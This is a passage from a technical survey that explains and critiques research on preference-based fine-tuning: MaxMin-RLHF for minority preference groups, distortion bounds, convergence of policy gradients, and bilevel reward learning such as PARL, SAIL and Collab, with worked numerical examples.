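where η(u) is the group's share of the feedback and D is the greatest possible length of the feature vector. The number ε comes from the total variation distance, which for a single comparison is the difference between two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. It is the distance from group u to some reference group j, minus the largest distance from any other group to j.

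The bound is informative only if ε is positive, so group u must be further from j than every other group is. With two groups, ε is the distance between them, 0.29 in the example. With three groups at equal distances from one another, ε is zero and the bound is uninformative, although a pooled model may suit none of them. The bound can also be very loose. With one feature, equal to 1 for fast and 0 for slow, the minority's actual mismatch is 1.07, but the bound shows only that it is at least 0.066.

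The main theorem, which the paper calls an impossibility result, turns this mismatch into an alignment gap: how much worse the RLHF policy scores on a group's own objective than the best policy for that group. The printed bound is

gap ≥ λ_ψ ε (1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L_π D²)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty, λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and L_π limits how fast the logarithm of a response's probability can change with that probability. The proof squares the mismatch, so the bound should contain ε²(1 − η(u))², which is smaller. Since nobody knows λ_ψ or L_π for a real language model, the theorem says little about the size of the gap.

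The theorem also does not support max-min, which rests on the egalitarian rule instead. The theorem compares the shared policy with one made for a single group, and no shared policy can match every group's own policy if the groups want different things. In the example, even max-min leaves the majority 0.4 and the minority 0.2 below their best.

### Finding the groups and training the policy

The training data usually don't record which group a person belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer it by expectation-maximisation. They start with one reward model per group and assign each person to the model that makes that person's choices most probable. They then refit each model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps. Whoever runs the method must choose the number of groups in advance.

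Policy training is also a loop, which repeatedly finds the group with the lowest current score and takes a policy gradient step to raise that score. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) showed that this max-min problem is equivalent to ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights that minimise the best achievable score. In the example these weights are 50/50. They correspond to the Lagrange multipliers in the primal-dual loop and, like them, do not determine the mixture without a KL penalty.

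The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated people giving feedback, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the same review can please both groups.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B and more directly opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the users, following instructions such as to prefer answers that a primary-school child could understand or answers that only a PhD student could. With 60 training users from two equally large groups, the clustering step assigned everyone to the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture of the two groups' preferences predicted 72% of the majority's choices but 42% of the minority's,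 which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found, in a controlled setting, that averaging preferences serves minority groups poorly.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates in per cent under each group's preference, listing first the group that was the majority in the 10:1 data.

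| Preferences | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / PhD-level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min beat the 10:1 model by at least 10 points for every minority, without doing worse for the majority. But its reward models were trained on evenly split groups, so the 1:1 model is a fairer comparison. Max-min's advantage over that model is 8 points in one case and 3 or less in the other five, which is not much on 50 prompts.

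### Small groups, arbitrary scales and average satisfaction

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested max-min on skewed data. In a replication of the film-review experiment, the minority came close to parity with the majority only when it made up about 20% of the data. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A group with 1% of the data therefore has a bound ten times as wide as the full dataset would give, so max-min may optimise for an inaccurate reward.

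Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative learns shared features from everyone's data and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted long explanations and supplied 5% of the data, this raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288, compared with 0.415 when training on the true rewards. But when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data, plain max-min did better. They also proved a sample bound for their method. The caution paper has one too, but *MaxMin-RLHF* does not.

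A deeper problem is that comparisons determine only differences in reward. Subtracting 1 from both of the majority's rewards in the example leaves every choice probability unchanged. But the majority now has 0 for fast and −0.6 for slow, so it is the worse-off group under any policy, and the max-min policy always goes fast. Wang and colleagues normalise the rewards before comparing them, because a reward that is always below the others largely determines the result. Some such step is unavoidable, and it means deciding how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

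They also object that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of computation and is unstable. MPO instead trains a separate policy for each preference and multiplies their probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model with three aims: helpful, harmless and humorous. Max-min is meant to maximise the lowest of the three win rates against the original model, but under a weak KL penalty that rate was 44.6% for max-min and 46.3% for MPO. Under a stronger penalty it was 46.1% for max-min, 53.1% for MPO and 50.0% for an equal-weight merger of the three separate models. The comparison is not like for like, though, because max-min used ready-made reward models while the other methods used policies trained on the preference data.

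Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether preference methods satisfy people even on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number s sets how sharply a person's choices respond to differences in utility. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. For people who choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the exact limit is 2.34, so no method can guarantee even half of the best achievable average utility.

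RLHF does worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with s when a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference model. In the example used to prove this, most comparisons involve a popular response C. The reference model almost never produces C, so the policy must in practice choose between A and B. The majority mildly likes A and gets no value from B, while a tiny minority loves B. That minority makes B win against C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model ranks B above A and the policy produces B almost exclusively. Optimizing a pooled reward can therefore harm the majority as well as the minority.

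Gölz and colleagues also show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head votes. Unlike max-min, it doesn't need to identify groups, which is an advantage when people are anonymous and make one comparison each, because there is then "no hope to cluster users". But it protects the average rather than the worst-off group. In the two-group example, fast wins 62% of the votes, so without a KL limit Nash learning always goes fast and the minority again gets 0.2. Gölz and colleagues do not analyse max-min, and they leave how to measure fairness as an open question.

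## Convergence of policy gradients, and reward learning as a two-level problem

Without the linear or concave structure that the primal-dual loop relies on, gradient ascent on a policy's parameters θ finds only points where small changes to θ no longer improve the policy. The quality of those points matters both for ordinary reinforcement learning and for *PARL*, which treats reward learning as an outer problem and assumes that the inner problem, training the policy, reaches its optimum.

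### Slopes, saddles and local optima

Suppose an agent moves twice, left or right each time. Two lefts earn 1, two rights earn 0.6, and a mixture earns nothing. The policy goes left with probability p on the first move and q on the second, and it is too crude to take the first move into account. Its expected reward is

J = pq + 0.6 (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is not concave, because the probabilities multiply. Always going right earns 0.6 and always going left earns 1, but the policy halfway between them earns only 0.4.

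J has a stationary point, where its slope is zero in every direction, at p = q = 0.375, and its value there is also 0.375. This is a saddle point, because J rises if p and q increase or decrease together and falls if they move in opposite directions. Always going right is a local optimum, since every small change lowers J, and always going left is the global optimum. Gradient ascent that starts with both probabilities below 0.375 ends at always going right, the worse of the two optima.

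### Unbiased gradients from runs of random length

In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) studied what gradient ascent can guarantee on such a landscape. (This is Kaiqing Zhang, not Junyu Zhang of the caution paper.) The first obstacle was estimating the gradient. The policy gradient formula requires a state-action pair drawn from λ and an estimate of Q, the discounted reward that follows it, and both are defined over an infinitely long run. The usual workaround is to stop every run after a fixed number of steps, which omits all later rewards and biases the estimate.

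Zhang and colleagues stop at random times instead. The agent first runs for T steps, where T = t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. These are the weights in the definition of λ, so the last pair of the run is a correct draw from λ. The agent then continues for T′ further steps, where T′ = t has probability (1 − √γ)γ^(t/2), and adds up the rewards with weights γ^(t/2). The run includes the reward at step t with probability γ^(t/2), and multiplying this by the weight gives the correct discount, γᵗ. The weights also keep the estimate bounded. An older version of the trick does not use longer runs on average for either purpose, but it leaves the rewards in the sum undiscounted, so a long run can produce an arbitrarily large estimate.

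At γ = 0.97, one gradient estimate takes about 100 transitions on average. The basic method only has to restart from the initial state, a much weaker requirement than the simulator in the papers on constraints and caution. A variant subtracts an estimate of the state's value to reduce noise, but it must return to the same state for a second run, so it needs something like a simulator.

With step sizes that shrink as 1/√k, the method needs about 1/ε² updates before the expected squared length of the gradient first falls to ε. With a constant step size, the average squared gradient settles at a level proportional to the step size. Both rates are standard for non-concave problems and guarantee only a stationary point, which could be the saddle in the example.

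### Escaping saddle points

To leave a saddle, an algorithm needs some movement along a direction in which J curves upwards. Zhang and colleagues get this movement from the noise in the gradient estimates. Their modified method takes small steps of constant size, with one larger step at regular intervals. The larger step pushes the policy slightly off the saddle, and the small steps that follow move it further away. The idea comes from an earlier paper on general stochastic gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in that paper's proof, which its authors then corrected.

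The method works only if the noise has a component along the upward direction. A gradient estimate is the product of an estimate of Q and the score, ∇ log π(a|s), so two conditions together are enough:

- All rewards have the same sign and are at least some fixed distance from zero, so the estimate of Q cannot vanish.
- The score varies in every direction of parameter space. Formally, its Fisher information matrix, the average of the score multiplied by its own transpose, has no eigenvalue below a fixed positive number.

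The first condition is easy to meet, because adding the same constant to every reward can give all rewards the same sign without changing the ranking of policies. This explains why shifting rewards, a common trick, might help training, although it also makes the gradient estimates noisier.

The second condition is harder to meet than the paper suggests. If an action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as in the earlier fast-and-slow example, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. Redundant parameters also violate the condition, but they do less harm because J does not change along a redundant direction, so moving that way would not help the policy escape a saddle point.

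Under these conditions, the method finds with high probability a policy where the gradient's length is at most ε and no direction curves upwards by more than √(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the curvature can change. It needs about 1/ε⁹ updates, up to a logarithmic factor, because each interval between large steps lasts about 1/ε⁵ updates and the analysis guarantees a gain in J of only about ε⁴ per interval. The plain method reaches a gradient of length ε in about 1/ε⁴ updates, since its ε² rate refers to the squared length. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁹ is a billion and 1/ε⁴ is ten thousand.

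In the title, "global" means that the method converges from any initial policy, but not necessarily to a global optimum. "(Almost)" refers to the two tolerances. "Locally optimal" depends on a further assumption that every saddle is strict, meaning that J curves upwards in at least one direction there. Some flat saddles lack such a direction. Zhang and colleagues assume strictness and do not derive it from the structure of an MDP. In the two-move example, the method may still settle on always going right even though every condition on the saddle holds.

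Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated pendulum that the agent must swing upright, with 30 runs per method. The unbiased gradients gave almost the same returns as a standard method with runs of fixed length, so removing the bias made little difference. Adding the occasional large steps raised the return. When they added 10 to every reward, which made some rewards positive and others negative, the return fell and varied more between runs. This agrees with the theory, but they did not measure the curvature where runs stalled, so the larger steps may have helped only because they were larger.

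### When stationary points are globally optimal

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a stronger result for a narrower class of policies, those with a separate probability for every action in every state. J is still not concave for these policies, but it satisfies gradient domination, which means that a policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times the best first-order improvement available. A policy that no small change can improve to first order is therefore globally optimal.

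The constant contains the mismatch coefficient. For each state, the share of time an optimal policy spends there is divided by the probability that training starts there, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If training never starts in a state that the optimal policy visits, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless.

The two-move example shows why both requirements matter. Suppose the policy has separate second-move probabilities after a left and after a right, and it always goes right. It never reaches the state after a left, so it gets no signal about what to do there and stays at 0.6. If some training runs start in that state, the policy learns to go left from it. A first move to the left is then worth 1 instead of 0, and the policy leaves the local optimum.

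With exact gradients, plain gradient ascent on the probabilities needs a number of updates proportional to |S||A|/ε² and to the square of the mismatch coefficient. The more common softmax form, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp θ(s,a), also converges to the global optimum if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training, but Agarwal and colleagues prove no rate for it. A deterministic optimum lies at infinite θ, and the gradient shrinks as θ moves toward it. Natural policy gradient corrects for this shrinkage and needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states or actions. For a softmax policy, its update multiplies each probability by the exponential of a score, like the fourth step of the primal-dual loop.

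Escaping saddle points cannot replace these requirements. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. A policy that picks the correct action less than a quarter of the time in every state almost never reaches the reward. For H = 1,000, their bound puts both the gradient and the curvature below 10⁻¹¹⁹, so the policy passes the test for an almost locally optimal one even though it is far from optimal. More careful use of the gradient does not solve this exploration problem.

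### Learned critics and objectives over λ

Running the policy again for every estimate of Q takes a lot of computation. Actor-critic methods instead train a second function, the critic, to predict Q and use its predictions in the gradient. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) how errors in the critic slow down the policy's learning. If the critic's error after k training steps falls faster than 1/√k, the policy still needs only about 1/ε² updates to bring the squared gradient down to ε. But the analysis assumes the critic takes about k training steps before the k-th policy update, so the total number of critic steps grows as 1/ε⁴. It also assumes that samples are independent, although consecutive steps of a real run depend on each other.

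Objectives such as caution have no ordinary Q function, because the value of a state-action pair depends on the rest of λ. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020), Junyu Zhang, Koppel, Bedi, Csaba Szepesvári and Mengdi Wang showed that the gradient is the solution of a saddle-point problem, which an algorithm can solve from sampled runs. Their method converges to the global optimum, and its error after t iterations shrinks as 1/t.

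Global convergence is possible because the objective is still concave in λ, so moving any policy's λ a fraction of the way toward the optimal λ closes at least that fraction of the gap in the objective. If changing the parameters can move λ along this path, the policy cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum. The crude policy in the two-move example cannot follow the path, because a mixture of always left and always right requires the second move to match the first, and this policy chooses the two moves independently.

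### The two levels of PARL

The analyses so far take the reward as given. In RLHF it comes from people's comparisons, and robotics versions of the method usually repeat three steps: train a policy on the current reward model, show people pairs of its runs, and refit the reward model to their choices. The third step treats the runs as fixed data, although a different reward model would have produced a different policy and therefore different runs for people to judge.

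Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write this dependence into the problem. Let ν be the parameters of the reward model, and V(ν,θ) the expected reward of policy θ under that model. Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to a person's actual choice between two runs, with the total reward of each run as its score. The problem is then

maximise over ν: G(ν) = E[ f ], with both runs drawn from the policy θ*(ν)

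where θ*(ν) maximises V(ν,θ) over θ

This is a bilevel problem, in which the outer objective depends on the solution of the inner problem. The inner solution also generates the data at the outer level, which in most earlier bilevel work came from a fixed distribution.

The parameters ν affect G in two ways, through the formula for f and through the runs that people compare. The gradient therefore has two terms:

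∇G(ν) = E[ ∇_ν f ] + E[ f · D · Σ ∇_θ log π(a|s) ]

The sum covers every step of both runs, and D = dθ*/dν is the rate at which the optimal policy changes with the reward model. The first term is ordinary reward fitting. The second uses the same identity as the policy gradient, with f in place of the reward.

D looks hard to compute, since θ* is the outcome of an entire training run. But at an optimum the slope is zero, so ∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0 for every ν. Differentiating this equation with respect to ν gives

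∇²_νθ V + D ∇²_θ V = 0, and so D = −∇²_νθ V (∇²_θ V)⁻¹

The mixed derivative measures how much a change in the reward changes the slope of the policy's objective. The inverse of the curvature converts this change in slope into a shift of the objective's peak, which is larger when the peak is flatter.

A one-step version of RLHF with a KL penalty shows the size of the effect. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model. Let ν be the difference between their rewards and θ the policy's log-odds. The optimum is θ* = ν/β, so D = 1/β. At β = 0.1, raising ν from 0 to 0.1 raises the policy's probability of giving the better response from 50% to 73%, which also changes the pairs that people see.

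The outer objective also has a weakness, because it measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices rather than how much they like the behaviour. Suppose there are two possible responses, whose true rewards differ by 2. A policy that always gives the better one produces only identical pairs, so people choose at random and even a perfect reward model gets an average f of −0.69. A policy that gives each response half the time gets −0.53, because half of its pairs contain both responses and people's choices between them are easier to predict. As written, the second term of the gradient can therefore favour a worse policy. The framework also allows outer objectives that avoid this problem, such as the energy a robot arm uses when a designer chooses where to put its workbench.

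### What the 1/T bound assumes

The algorithm, A-PARL, replaces θ* with the result of K policy gradient steps and then takes one step on ν. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the squared length of ∇G, averaged over T outer steps, shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof sets K = t + 1 at outer step t, so the distance to θ* shrinks geometrically and the errors it causes in the outer gradient have a finite sum.

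The paper calls this a sample complexity bound, but it counts outer steps and assumes exact gradients and second derivatives. A thousand outer steps involve about 500,000 policy updates, and each would need many samples in practice. The bound also guarantees only a stationary point of G.

Some assumptions are close to those of Zhang and colleagues, whom the paper cites for them: bounded rewards, a bounded score, and first and second derivatives of log π that do not change too abruptly. Rewards must also change smoothly with ν, and the outer gradient with θ. The most demanding assumption concerns the inner problem, which must have a unique optimum and satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

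‖∇_θ V‖² ≥ (μ/2) · (V(θ*) − V(θ))

for some fixed μ > 0. This is a form of gradient domination, so it rules out bad stationary points. In addition, every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix ∇²_θ V must stay a fixed distance from zero, or its inverse could blow up.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that softmax policies satisfy this assumption, but the result of Agarwal and colleagues suggests they do not. Without a penalty, a deterministic optimum lies at infinite θ, where the curvature vanishes, so there is no finite θ* to differentiate. The best policy can also change abruptly. In the two-move example, it switches from always left to always right as ν, the reward for two rights, passes 1. A KL penalty removes both problems in the one-step example, but *PARL*'s inner problem has no such penalty. The printed formula for the curvature matrix also omits the products of scores that appear when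 differentiating the policy gradient.

A large language model would fit these assumptions much less well. Its curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with seven billion parameters has a matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Many different parameter settings give the same policy, which makes the optimum non-unique and some eigenvalues exactly zero. The formula for D is also valid only at an optimum, and developers stop training long before the model reaches one.

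The experiments used simulated robots on walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on door-opening and button-pressing tasks from Meta-World. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, adding some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes to imitate people. A-PARL performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. After 500,000 steps on the door task, A-PARL opened the door, while PEBBLE, the main baseline, got stuck.

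The two methods shared their hyperparameters, so the comparison suggests that the extra gradient term helps. But the plots average only five runs, and the implementation used first-order approximations instead of full second derivatives. The speed-up therefore supports the idea of accounting for the policy's response, but not the exact algorithm in the theorem.

### After PARL

Later work has mostly tried to avoid the inverse curvature matrix. Shen, Yang and Chen, in a 2025 journal paper on bilevel reinforcement learning, move the inner problem into the outer objective as a penalty:

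maximise over ν and θ: G(ν,θ) − w · [ max over θ′ of V(ν,θ′) − V(ν,θ) ]

The bracket is the amount by which θ falls short of the best policy for the current reward, and w sets how heavily that shortfall is penalized. The method requires only first derivatives, but it still has to estimate the best achievable V. *PARL* lacks a bound on the number of samples needed, and Gaur and colleagues gave one of about 1/ε³ for bilevel reinforcement learning. Koppel's 2026 paper with Zeng, Bhatt and others also avoids second derivatives and combines the bilevel approach with an actor-critic method.

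SAIL, a 2024 workshop paper by Ding, Chakraborty, Koppel and others, applies the two-level view to language models. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to write the reward in terms of the policy, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons. This reduces the two levels to one optimization problem over the policy, so there is no inner training run to differentiate through. The model can then generate new responses during training and learn from comparisons of them. The method assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, which is only approximately true of a real model.

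Collab, a 2025 conference paper that Koppel also co-authored, chooses among several language models at every token without changing their weights. It bases each choice on an estimate of the long-run reward that would follow. This estimate is the Q function again, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Collab achieved up to 1.56 times the average reward of the earlier decoding method, but that ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which preference comparisons do not determine.
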